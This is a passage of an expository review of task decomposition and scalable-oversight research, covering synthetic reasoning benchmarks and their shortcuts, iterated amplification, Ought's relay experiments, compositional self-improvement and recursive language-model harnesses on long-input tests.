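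Distractors of this kind make the text less natural than a novel with a few odd sentences inserted. Few people would write thousands of statements about how the parrots in one zoo relate to the monkeys in another, or repeatedly ask for nearly the same poem.

### Answers that are easy to guess

*ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) introduces a generator with many more settings. Experimenters can choose the number of people or objects, whether their relations form a chain or a branching tree, the order of the sentences, the style of the wording and the type of filler. The puzzles involve comparisons of size or age, networks of friends, chains of syllogisms and family records. New puzzles generated with the same settings gave similar scores, so researchers can publish their settings and replace any puzzles that may have ended up in a model's training data.

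Even with this much control, a puzzle can have a shortcut. One published sample describes friendships among ten people and asks whom Daisey should give a message to so that it reaches Tierra fastest. The path has five steps, but Daisey appears in only one sentence, as a friend of Creola, so the answer must be Creola wherever Tierra is in the network. A worker who sees only that window can answer correctly, although they can't be sure that Daisey has no other friends. If the program draws its trees uniformly at random, each person in a ten-person tree has a 43% chance of having just one friend. This resembles the degree shortcut from the second section. A designer can avoid it by choosing a sender with several friends or by asking for the number of steps, as Liu and colleagues do in other experiments.

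Background knowledge can also reveal the answer. A reader doesn't need any clues to know that whales are larger than minnows. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models did better when the statements in a puzzle agreed with the real world than when they contradicted it, and some did worse than chance on the contradictory ones. Accuracy was in between when the program replaced the names with random strings such as "3x0Bn". Random names remove the effect of prior knowledge, but they make the puzzles less like ordinary writing.

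A third problem is that some answers come up too often. Two people picked at random from a tree are usually close together, so a reader who always guesses a short distance will often be right. Liu and colleagues therefore record the properties of each puzzle, such as its answer and the distance it involves. They discard a new puzzle if its value for one of these properties is already twice as common as the rarest value. A yes-or-no test can still end up with twice as many yeses as noes, which would inflate the scores of models that leaned towards yes, as several did. Stricter balancing is possible, but the puzzles then contain many more long paths than ordinary networks do.

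Liu and colleagues also tested what makes a longer puzzle harder. They lengthened the friendship puzzles with passages from novels, irrelevant sentences about the same people, or more people. At equal length, adding people lowered accuracy by far the most. This could be because the new friendships are better distractors or because larger networks have longer paths. The results for individual path lengths suggest that path length matters more, at least for the strongest models. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro stayed accurate in networks of up to 70 people as long as the path had fewer than six steps.

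### More than one valid answer

The coat puzzle is small enough for a program to check all 18 worlds. With 20 people and 20 coats, there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to match them, so the program needs a more efficient solver or a way to build the puzzle that guarantees a single answer.

Arithmetic puzzles can have several answers without looking ambiguous. Suppose a zoo's penguins have 12 chicks in total, and the number of chicks per penguin is 7 minus the number of penguins. The zoo could have three penguins with four chicks each or four penguins with three chicks each. Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem when they hid some starting quantities so that the solver had to work backwards. This turned some of the puzzles into quadratic equations. They made such cases rarer but do not claim to have eliminated them.

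Other ambiguities come from what the text leaves out. If a problem lists the lions and monkeys in a zoo and asks for the total number of animals, the zoo might also have bears that the problem doesn't mention. Zhou and colleagues tell the model to assume that unmentioned animals don't exist. For family records, Liu and colleagues make sure no two families share both a name and an address, and they accept any valid answer if there are several. Rules like these make the answer certain, but readers of real documents often have to decide for themselves whether a list is complete or whether two records refer to the same family.

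Livelier wording can bring the ambiguity back. Liu and colleagues had Gemini Pro write replacements for plain statements of friendship, and in one of them Daisey "always respects Creola's opinions". The program counts this as a mutual friendship, but a person could respect a colleague's opinions without being their friend.

### Stories written by a language model

In *MuSR*, Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) went further towards natural text by having GPT-4 write whole stories around a hidden set of facts. In their murder mysteries, a program picks one of two suspects as the murderer and gives that person a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets two of the three and a suspicious detail that proves nothing, such as links to a gang. GPT-4 breaks each fact down into smaller ones, some of which go into the story, while the reader must supply the others from common sense.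 A filter rejects breakdowns that give too much away, for example by using the word "motive". GPT-4 then writes a chapter about each suspect, and the program joins the chapters into a story of about 900 words.

The designer controls the hidden facts and how many steps of reasoning lead to them, but has less control over the prose. When GPT-4 wrote a murder mystery from all the facts at once, fewer than 70% of the facts could be inferred from the story, as judged by GPT-4 itself. Writing in chapters raised this to over 90%. If a necessary fact is missing, the program's answer may no longer follow from the story.

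Sprague and colleagues had three people solve each story in a sample. The majority answer matched the program's on 94% of the murder mysteries, 95% of the puzzles about where someone would look for an object, and all of the puzzles about assigning people to tasks. In the assignment puzzles, the best choice had to beat every other by at least two points on a hidden scale, so that small differences in how readers understood the wording would not change the answer. On the full sets, GPT-4 scored 80% on the murder mysteries, 61% on the object puzzles and 68% on the assignment puzzles when given a description of how to reason. Those scores are from 2023 and are a poor guide to how current models perform.

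Sprague and colleagues also tested simple shortcuts. Naming the suspect with the longest chapter was right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. In the object puzzles, naming the most frequently mentioned place was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 24.6% for random guessing. The researchers call both results near chance, but with 256 object puzzles, the difference is about four standard errors, so the second shortcut works better than guessing.

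The chapters are a bigger problem for a team of bounded workers, because one window is enough to solve the mystery. A worker who reads one suspect's chapter can see whether that suspect has a means, a motive and an opportunity. If so, that suspect is the murderer, and if not, the other one is.

Splitting up the chapters would only partly fix the leak. Suppose one window has everything about motives, another everything about means and a third everything about opportunities. In a third of the mysteries, the innocent suspect has no motive, so a worker who reads the first window can identify the murderer. In the rest, both suspects have a motive and the worker has to guess. Overall, the worker is right with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 67%. Some leakage remains because a motive is evidence of guilt by itself, whereas a green coat doesn't incriminate anyone until the reader knows who owns it.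 Most real evidence is probably more like the motive, so a puzzle without leakage needs a somewhat unusual plot.

Sprague and colleagues could rely on human readers because their stories are short. If a story were three hundred pages long, one person would have to read all of it, or a team would have to divide it up, to check that GPT-4 had included every clue and added no misleading ones.

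## What did the first oversight experiments on such tasks show?

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small tasks that an ordinary program can solve exactly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, describes the solutions as algorithms "which we pretend we don't know". The pretence is useful because it leaves the overseer able to split a question into parts but not to answer it. The expert H was a hand-written program rather than a person. It knew how to split each question, and the model X had to learn from the answers that H put together with X's help. The researchers used the true answers only for scoring and for training a comparison model.

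### The five tasks

In each task, the input (the paper calls it the context) is a set of facts. H learns about them only by asking primitive questions, which the program answers at once and always correctly. X answers all the other sub-questions. At full size, the tasks are:

| Task | Context | Question | Primitive questions | How H splits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of 64 items | What is σ^k(x), for k from 2 to 63? | What is σ(x)? | Halve k |
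| Sequential assignments | A table for a function f, and 64 definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | What is the definition of x? What is f(a, b)? | Look up the definition, evaluate y and z, then look up f |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits | What is the total for all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1*0`? | What is the value of one string? | Fill the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the totals |
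| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way edges | How far is it from x to y? | What is a random neighbour of x? Is there an edge from x to y? | Find the first point z on the path, ask how far it is from z to y, and add 1 |
| Union find | 64 points in eight separate trees, each with one labelled point | What is the label in x's tree? | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label? | Find a point on the way to the label, and ask the same question about that point |

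Permutation powering is pointer chasing, and sequential assignments is a branching version of it. Wildcard search is aggregation.

To find σ⁵(3) on the eight slips from the first section, H uses the rule σ⁵(x) = σ(σ²(σ²(x))):

1. H asks X for σ²(3). The slips lead from 3 to 6 to 4, so X should answer 4.
2. H asks X for σ²(4). The slips lead from 4 to 8 to 1, so X should answer 1.
3. H asks the primitive question "What is σ(1)?" and gets 5, which is the answer.

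The chain runs through five slips, and H has looked at only one of them.

In wildcard search, the pattern `01*10*` matches four strings. To find the total of their values, H asks X for the totals of `01010*` and `01110*` and adds them. Each of those patterns has one star, so H could answer either question with two primitive questions. If 010100 has the value 1, 010101 has −1, and 011100 and 011101 both have 1, the two totals are 0 and 2, so the answer is 2. A pattern of six stars matches all 64 strings, so its total depends on the whole context, but H still only adds two numbers. X can answer the two questions in either order, unlike the two questions about σ⁵(3).

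Without a trained model to answer the sub-questions, these rules would be slow. In sequential assignments, eight of the 64 variables start with fixed values, and each of the others depends on a random pair of earlier ones. If every pair were the two variables just before, evaluating the last variable by pure recursion would take about 590 billion lookups of fixed values, because the same variables would be evaluated repeatedly. Random lists rarely require that many lookups, but they also involve repeated evaluation.

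The shortest path task works differently from the others. To find the first point on the path from x to y, H begins by asking X the same question. H then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by drawing a random neighbour of x, and checks which of the two are neighbours of x. If both are, H asks X how far each one is from y and keeps the nearer. (The paper has H measure the distances from the wrong point, evidently a slip.) A team of workers who followed these rules would never finish, because answering the question requires first answering the same question. The rules make sense only for a model that is still learning. If X estimates distance better than guessing would, H's choice will tend to be better than X's first suggestion, and X can learn from it.

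### Four processes at once

Each task needed tens of millions of training answers, far more than a human expert could help to produce. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, H', to imitate H, and ran four processes in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every sub-question, sub-answer and final answer.
2. H' trains on these records to predict what H would ask next and what it would finally answer.
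3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on those questions and answers.

H' needs new records throughout training because the sub-answers from X change as X learns, and H' has to predict how H would respond to them. Early on, many sub-answers make no sense, and H then returns a question mark instead of an answer.

In permutation powering, X learns to answer easy questions first, and H uses those answers to work out harder ones. H can find second and third powers from primitive questions alone, so H's answers for those powers are soon almost all correct, and X learns them. H can then find the fourth to seventh powers by asking X for second and third powers. The range doubles each time, until X's answers for powers 16 to 31 are good enough for H to find powers 32 to 63.

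Errors could build up from one level to the next. Suppose X gets 99% of questions right at the lowest level, and every question at the next level needs two correct answers from the level below. If errors are independent and X copies H's answers perfectly, accuracy falls to 98% one level up and 85% four levels up. The paper's accuracy curves show this kind of lag, with X always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitates, and the team slightly less accurate at each level than X is one level below. But the lag did not stop X from learning the highest powers. One likely reason is that the correct answers all follow one rule and the wrong ones don't, so a model that trains on millions of answers can learn the rule despite some bad examples.

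Training began with contexts of size 8 and moved towards 64. The size went up whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its own training data, not counting the question marks, which are easy to predict. Because the method is meant for questions without an answer key, this threshold measures agreement with the answers H' and X produced together, some of which were wrong.

### How it compared with ordinary training

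The comparison model trained on the true answers and, like X, started with small contexts. X learned all five tasks to similar accuracy and was at most modestly slower. A third of the test questions were the smallest size, which could have hidden failures on large ones, but Christiano and colleagues report that the curves look essentially the same for the hardest questions reached so far. OpenAI stressed in its announcement that the aim was to match ordinary training with less information, not to beat it.

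Amplification reduced how often the overseer, H, had to help. Learning from true answers took tens of millions of examples, at least 400 times more than the number of calls amplification made to H on any task. It called on H 6,000 times for sequential assignments, 7,000 for permutation powering, 10,000 for wildcard search, 20,000 for union find and 24,000 for shortest path. However, amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because producing one training answer meant running X and H' between 3 and 10 times each.

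The comparison understates how much work the overseer would usually have to do. H's rules are short and simple, so H' needed at most tens of thousands of examples to learn them, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more. H' also had unlimited access to perfect answers to the primitive questions. In OpenAI's example of defending a computer network, the smallest piece of work is judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious. That takes some expertise and can go wrong, unlike looking up the answer to a primitive question.

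### The overseer's window and the learner's

In the 2018 experiment, X received the whole context, while H and H' handled only short questions and answers. The experiment therefore did not test a system in which every worker sees only a small part of the input. Six layers of the network first processed all the facts together, and three more layers used the result to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues reused the output of the first six layers for every question about the same context, which made training about ten times faster.

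Only the overseer was limited to seeing part of the input. When H asked X for σ²(3), X could see the complete permutation. Pointer chasing is usually hard to divide among workers because they need to communicate, but that difficulty did not arise here because no two workers held different parts of the input.

This also means that X did not have to solve the tasks the way H split them. The splitting only produced training answers, and Christiano and colleagues point out that X may find its own method that treats the problem as a whole. For permutation powering, X could in principle compose whole tables by repeated doubling, since it has the entire permutation to work with, but the accuracy curves can't show whether it did. They see this freedom as an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering them together. But the freedom also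 makes the experiment different from factored cognition as Ought had described it, where all progress has to go through written questions and answers that someone could read.

The experiment tested whether a model can learn a difficult function of a whole input from an overseer who handles only small pieces. On these five tasks it could, and training stayed stable even though the model was learning from answers that depended on the model itself. That was not obvious beforehand, since a model that trains on its own mistakes might have become less accurate. The experiment did not test whether an overseer can find a good way to split a question, because the researchers had written the rules for splitting themselves.

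### GPT-3 on nested arithmetic

H, H' and X were each built for a single task. EleutherAI used a general language model, GPT-3, and gave it worked examples instead of training it. On the nested arithmetic from the first section, working step by step helped at all three difficulty levels and raised accuracy from 4.4% to 39% at the middle one.

Writing out steps also gives a model more computation, because it produces more text. To check whether this explained the improvement, EleutherAI ran the direct version again with enough blank spaces before the equals sign to match the length of the step-by-step version. Accuracy was slightly lower than without the spaces, at 14%, 2.8% and 1.5% from the easiest level to the hardest, so the improvement came from the written steps themselves.

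Many of the failures were malformed responses, which had the wrong number of steps or a step that could not be read as arithmetic, often because a bracket was missing. The share of malformed responses rose from 4.5% on the easiest expressions to 46% on the hardest. GPT-3 had to copy the rest of the expression correctly at every step, which a worker given only one bracket to evaluate would not have had to do.

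EleutherAI's other synthetic task comes closer to that arrangement. A function h is defined by two values of a function g, and g by two values of a function f. In one kind of call, GPT-3 lists which values it needs, and in another it receives those values and combines them. This gave accuracies of 22%, 5.7% and 0.9% at the three levels of difficulty, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and zero when GPT-3 answered directly. If two sub-answers are each right 22% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 5% of the time. Most of the drop to 5.7% could therefore come from needing twice as many correct answers.

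The sample prompts that EleutherAI published for this task contain mistakes. One worked example gives f(5) as 5 but then calculates with 44, the correct value. In another, the values GPT-3 is told to look up don't match the function's definition. If the experiment used the same text, GPT-3 was shown the wrong procedure, and the scores understate what it could have done.

EleutherAI also tried school word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 got 21% to 22% of them right with or without worked steps, hardly better than guessing. The steps in these problems often leave out necessary knowledge, such as that distance is speed times time, and no single procedure solves them all. But GPT-3 did so badly on them that the result is little evidence about decomposition. All of these scores are now only of historical interest.

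### People working in relay

In Ought's experiments, people had to work out for themselves how to decompose the task. In the relay experiment from the first section, programmers took ten-minute turns and shared a document for notes and an editor for code. In a progress report, Ought (2018) says it wanted to see which strategies people would find without a fixed structure. It reports 281 attempts on the 40 puzzles.

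The puzzles averaged about seven turns each, or 70 minutes, which is within the range that one player would have needed alone. Fifteen had fewer than five turns. Many puzzles therefore got no more time than a single person might have needed, and each new player spent part of that time reading the notes. The players solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but this is weak evidence that the puzzles can't be divided. Some of the players could not have solved them alone either, which Ought notes makes it harder to blame the failures on decomposition.

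The relay also differed from the tasks in the earlier sections by limiting players' time. A Project Euler puzzle fits in a few lines, and every player could read all of it, along with everything earlier players had left behind. As in synthetic tasks, the answers are certain, because the website checks them. But the experiment did not test whether people can answer a question when each sees only part of the input.

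Players gradually found helpful ways of working. They spent part of their turn preparing the next one, restated the problem in simpler terms, wrote tests for the parts they had finished, and kept a list of tasks that were ready to start. Most people needed several attempts to learn that a small, clear contribution was more useful than getting as far as possible in ten minutes. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies work best.

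During the same months, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with a stricter format. Between seven and ten people answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and each person saw one sub-question at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours in this format. Ought concluded that short time limits made people frantic and that it might work better to limit how much text they could read and write, for example to 400 characters, which would be a window in the sense used here. It also planned to save time by letting some participants with full information answer the less interesting sub-questions. Ought reported that it ran the sessions to develop methods, not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

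### Training on composed answers in 2026

In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) proposed trying amplification on school mathematics and on predicting what computer programs do. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned more closely to the 2018 design in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They cite the 2018 paper as a precedent and ask when a model can improve by training on answers put together from its own answers to easier questions.

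Shin and colleagues first trained small models on correct answers to easy problems. A fixed rule then combined the model's answers to two or more small problems into an answer to a larger one, the model trained on the result, and the cycle repeated with larger problems. In one task, the model learned to find routes through a single room and then through chains of up to 13 rooms. In another, it went from adding numbers of 3 to 7 digits to adding numbers of up to 23 digits. Training on these combined answers extended what the models could do in every task. The researchers also looked for ways to make the method fail.

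They express the main condition as an inequality. Let ε be the chance that at least one of the small answers is wrong, and ξ the chance that the rule gives a wrong result even when all the small answers are right. The error rate of the composed answers is then at most ε + ξ. They are certain to be better training material than the model's own direct answers if

ε + ξ < the model's error rate when it answers the large problem directly.

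Christiano and colleagues expressed the same idea in words when they required the team to do better than X alone. In permutation powering and wildcard search, ξ was zero because the rules for splitting the tasks are mathematical identities.

Accuracy on chains of rooms depended heavily on how well the model solved single rooms. A model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms ended with an average of 81% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19%.

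Faulty rules caused a different kind of failure. One such rule adds blocks of digits separately and writes the results side by side. To add 1160 and 2245, it adds 11 and 22 to get 33, adds 60 and 45 to get 105, and writes 33105. The right answer is 3405, because the 1 from 105 should carry into the left block. Training on such answers at first helped the model and then made it worse. The model improved again when every example with a carry between blocks was left out. It also learned to handle such carries in the test, probably because it had seen carries inside the blocks.

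Removing incorrect examples did not help when it left out a whole kind of case. The model had to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string, and a rule composed the answer by taking the longer of the longest runs in its two halves. For 01111 and 11200, the rule gives a run of four ones, but the joined string has a run of six. If such examples are removed, no composed answer is longer than the longest run in either half. Accuracy fell close to zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half.

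This resembles the ballot piles where each worker reported only the winner. If the report on each half also included the lengths of the runs at its two ends, the rule could add the two runs that meet at the join and get six. The task divides well, but Shin and colleagues' deliberately simple rule collects too little information from each half. An overseer who had written such a rule for a question without known answers would have had no easy way to notice the problem.

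Sometimes a model can learn to solve harder problems without a decomposer. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own direct answers to progressively harder problems, and the models went from 10-digit to 100-digit addition. Shin and colleagues found that training on direct answers gave little or no improvement on addition or room navigation in their own set-up. The 2018 experiment did not compare its method with training on direct answers, but X's answers were random at first, so they gave it nothing useful to learn from.

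### Weaker judges and smaller windows

Other recent oversight experiments mostly limit something such as the overseer's ability, rather than what it can see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a weaker model the full problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, and tests whether a critic's arguments help it judge that answer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also studies debates between models, using existing sets of questions about stories, logical deductions and general knowledge. In both, the difficulty comes from the gap in ability between the judge and the model it judges.

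Work on reliability has returned to small windows. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used a separate language model call for each move, and the system completed more than a million moves without an error.

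It could do this because it checked each move by voting. An even chance of a perfect game requires an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves, which is lower than a single call can be expected to achieve. The system therefore kept asking for the same move until one answer led by a set number of votes, and it discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. If each call is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and there is only one possible wrong answer, then requiring a three-vote lead gives about one expected wrong move in the whole game, and requiring a four-vote lead gives about 0.01.

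*LEAD* (2026) includes a similar method among its baselines. Each call receives only the current position, with no record of earlier moves, and returns one move and the next position, so these workers are more tightly bounded than X was in 2018. But the current position fits easily in one window and is all a worker needs to find the next move. The prompts also supply a strategy for the puzzle, so the workers have to carry out a known decomposition reliably, as in the parity and k-hop experiments, rather than find one.

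## What happens when models can search, program and delegate?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how to divide the input and what each worker would see. Zhang and colleagues leave both decisions to a model. Their recursive language model never loads the whole input into its window. The input sits on a computer, and the model works on it by writing code:

1. The system stores the input as a variable, which is a name that code can use to refer to the text.
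2. The model receives the question and a short description of the input, such as its length and its first few words.
3. The model writes some code, for example to print twenty lines from the middle. The computer runs it and returns whatever it prints, cut short if there is too much.
4. The code can also send a slice of the input to another model, with a question about it. Such a request is a sub-call.
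5. The model keeps writing code until it has stored an answer in a second variable, and the system returns that answer.

To find the most common hidden label in an OOLONG input, a model might write code that splits the input into batches of fifty lines, sends each batch to a separate model for labeling, and counts the labels. The same short loop works for ten batches or ten thousand. The code stores the replies in a list, so the first model needs to read only the totals.

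Ought described a similar system in 2018, with isolated workers, sub-questions, and pointers in place of long texts. But Ought's workers had to write every sub-question themselves, whereas a program can send thousands in a loop.

### GPT-5 with and without sub-calls

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 write the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answer the sub-calls. These are the scores out of 100:

| Set-up | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
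|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the whole input | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code and one layer of sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two layers | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three layers | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The paper calls the number of layers recursion depth. With one layer, the models that receive sub-calls only read and answer, but with two or three, they can also write code and make their own sub-calls.

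The code-only row helps separate the effect of programming from that of delegated judgment. On OOLONG, code without sub-calls did worse than plain reading, and allowing sub-calls added 20 to 22 points. This makes sense because a program can count labels but cannot decide which label a text should have. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer is a long list of pairs of users, code alone raised the score from almost nothing to 43.9, since a program can easily write out the list. Sub-calls added another 14 to 32 points.

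Missing one user means missing many pairs, so these gains look larger than they are. A system that lists no wrong users scores 43.9 by finding about 53% of the right ones and 76.0 by finding about 78%.

The code-only scores still reflect some judgment by the model, because it can print passages and read them. It can also guess from keywords. Qwen3-Coder, an open model in the same experiments, did this on these tasks when it had no sub-calls, and it scored 43.5 on OOLONG, compared with 36.0 when it read the whole input and 48.0 with one layer of sub-calls. Keywords probably work well here because the items are questions sorted by type of answer. The answer to a question that starts with "who" is usually a person, and the answer to one that starts with "how many" is usually a number.

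More layers did not help Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG. Its score dropped to 26.0 with two layers and was 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the model's frequent syntax errors, which made sub-calls fail at every layer.

The benefit of sub-calls is also less certain than the table suggests. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) reran the OOLONG test with GPT-5 and got 53.0 with sub-calls and 50.5 without. Sub-calls added 2.5 points in this experiment and 20 in the other. The test has only 50 questions. If each answer is marked either right or wrong, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, so neither experiment is large enough to establish how much sub-calls add.

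On a search task, the rerun reversed the ranking of code alone and code with sub-calls. Each question came with 1,000 web documents (6 to 11 million tokens), and the answer depended on a few of them. In the original experiment, GPT-5 got 88.0% right with code alone and 91.3% with one layer of sub-calls. In the rerun, it got 89.7% with code alone and 86.0% with sub-calls. When only a few passages matter, finding them with code seems to be most of what the task requires.

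### When the input is short enough to read

Alizadeh and colleagues also used OOLONG inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 50 questions at each length, and about 500 questions from LongBench-v2, a collection of tests on long documents, conversations and code. Below 131,000 tokens, the recursive system often did worse than the same model reading the whole input.

This partly conflicts with the original paper, in which the recursive system consistently beat GPT-5 beyond about 16,000 tokens on needle tests, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. On LongBench-v2, recursion helped more with code and structured data than with documents and conversations, where the evidence is harder to split into separate pieces. With every sub-call, the model may also ask the wrong question or lose information in the reply, so delegating is a poor choice if it could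 have read the text itself. In Xu and colleagues' framework, too, splitting becomes worthwhile only beyond some length.

Alizadeh and colleagues argue that recursion is not the main reason these systems work. They had the model write eight programs for each question and used the most common answer. They then ranked the programs that gave this answer by confidence and length, but by their own formulas this can't change the answer. Without any sub-calls, GPT-5 scored 60.7 on OOLONG this way, compared with 53.0 for a single recursive attempt. The comparison favors the new method because eight attempts use far more computation than one, although they run in parallel and take about as long. Eight attempts with sub-calls scored 65.5, so delegation still seemed to help a little.

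### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. A recursive language model is one kind of harness. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained an open model with 30 billion parameters in several harnesses, using only short inputs, then tested on inputs 2 to 64 times longer. For OOLONG, the training inputs were 32,000 tokens long and the test inputs were 256,000.

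Without a harness, the model often did best on the short training tasks but did not do as well on long ones. In the recursive harness, it learned more slowly, but its scores on long inputs stayed close to its scores on short ones. This is probably because a longer input mostly changes how many times a loop runs. Each sub-call still receives a passage of familiar length, and the model writing the code has written similar code before.

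On GraphWalks, where the model has to follow links through a long list, the model learned a short program that works at any length with every harness that kept the input outside its window. No such program exists for OOLONG, because the model has to read the items. On that task, a more conventional coding agent learned methods that stopped working on longer inputs, such as having its helpers read a fixed part of the data or writing long lists by hand. What the model learned with the recursive harness generalised best, even to a new subject, from sorting questions by answer type to recognising spam.

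Finding a decomposition for an unfamiliar kind of task was harder, and much of the gain depended on another model supplying one. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 46.1 on eight difficult long-input tests in the recursive harness. Training on the six short tasks raised this only to 48.5. To improve it further, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 some separate examples from each test, along with earlier attempts, and asked it to propose a program that would solve the test. Opus 5.5 then created artificial tasks that the same program would solve. After Qwen3.8-27B trained on solutions to these tasks, written with the program as a hint, its average rose to 58.5.

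Hints also matter without any training. In the original paper on recursive language models, Zhang and colleagues test GPT-5.2 on problems made of sub-problems that depend on one another. The model solved 38.7% by itself, 50.6% in the recursive harness, and 65.6% when the harness included hints on how to break the problems down. On the mathematics part, its score fell from 26.0% by itself to 5.6% in the harness without hints, but rose to 32.0% with them. On this evidence, at least, current models can carry out a decomposition much more reliably than they can think of one.

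### Searching a stored input

A model can handle a long text without other models if it can search for the parts it needs. In selective reading, the input is in a file, and the model searches it with tools and loads only the passages it finds. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with giving a model the whole text.

In the tests below, they limited the model's window to 16,000 tokens. It could search the files for words or patterns, and read up to 8,000 characters at a time. When the window reached 12,000 tokens, the model wrote notes on its progress and started again with only the question and the notes. These are the results, in percent:

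| Test | Opus 4.5, whole input | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole input | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, average recall | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| BABILong, accuracy | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| Counting-Stars, average score | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Counting-Stars, exact match | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |

BABILong hides simple facts in books. Counting-Stars scatters 32 marked numbers through a text, and the model must report all of them. For some questions, the text first gives a wrong number and then corrects it.

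The comparisons on RULER and BABILong are probably unfair to whole-input reading. The RULER inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, but Opus 4.5 can take only 200,000. Belcak and colleagues do not explain what they did with the rest, but their token counts suggest they cut it off for both models. The BABILong inputs came in five lengths from 64,000 to 1 million tokens. If the 550 questions were spread evenly over lengths that roughly double each time, the full inputs would add up to about 216 million tokens. Opus 4.5 received 72 million in total, and GPT-5.6 Sol received only 69 million, even though it can take more than a million tokens at once.

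A model can't find a fact in text it never received. This would also explain why the whole-input scores were only 60% and 80% on a plain needle test with documents of up to 500,000 tokens, even though recent models usually find such needles easily.

Counting-Stars is a fairer comparison, because its inputs are at most 128,000 tokens and fit in both models' windows. Selective reading also helped there, but much less. Average scores were already close to 100% without it. With it, Opus 4.5 got 156 of the 192 questions completely right instead of 125, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 156 instead of 147. Regardless of the baselines, it is impressive that a model with a 16,000-token window scored more than 90% on BABILong inputs as long as a million tokens.

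Belcak and colleagues did not test OOLONG (their LOONG is an unrelated collection of questions about reports, legal cases and papers). This matters because most of their synthetic tests suit a search tool. The marked numbers in Counting-Stars, for example, are easy to search for once the model has seen one of them. The researchers attribute the perfect scores on the plain needle test to words that the needles share with the questions. On two tests with natural documents, Opus 4.5 read hardly more as the documents got longer, which suggests that the answers depended on only a few passages. On OOLONG, the answer depends on nearly every item, so a model would have to read more as the input grew.

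### A moving window is a sequence of workers

The claim that no window is enough is about what one window reveals by itself. It still holds if a model with a 16,000-token window can answer questions about a million tokens, because a model that reads a passage, writes notes, discards the passage and moves on has used many windows. In terms of information, the model reading the second passage is equivalent to a new worker who has received a message from the worker who read the first.

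In one experiment, Belcak and colleagues ended the conversation after every action and began the next one with only the task and the notes. Opus 4.5 fixed 70.2% of a set of real software problems this way, compared with 70.0% when it kept its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 82.4%, compared with 84.4% with its full history. This setup closely resembles Ought's relay, although the relay was far less successful. In both, the most useful notes restated the task and listed what remained to be done, with any facts needed for it, rather than recounting what had happened so far.

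The mathematics of reading in pieces is older than these agents. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Long-LLMs A Necessity For Long-Context Tasks?*, limited models to 4,000 tokens at a time and let them carry notes from one piece to the next. In their pilot tests, this did as well as or better than giving GPT-4 the whole input. Part of their argument uses the chain rule for mutual information. For windows X₁ to Xₙ and an answer Y, the rule is

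I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁) + … + I(Xₙ; Y | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁).

Each term is the information about Y that a window adds for a reader who remembers all the earlier windows. If the windows are pieces of a row of fair coin flips and Y is the parity of the row, every term is zero except the last, which is one bit. A reader who sees only the last window learns nothing about Y, because the parity also depends on the earlier flips.

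Qian and colleagues then replace the memory of earlier windows with compressed notes. This loses nothing as long as the notes keep everything relevant to the answer, and for parity one bit is enough. They conclude that most long tasks are "short-context solvable", which they describe as finding a small part of the input that contains the information needed for the answer. That description fits a needle test well, but it doesn't fit parity, because the answer depends on every flip. A small window works for parity only because the notes can be so short.

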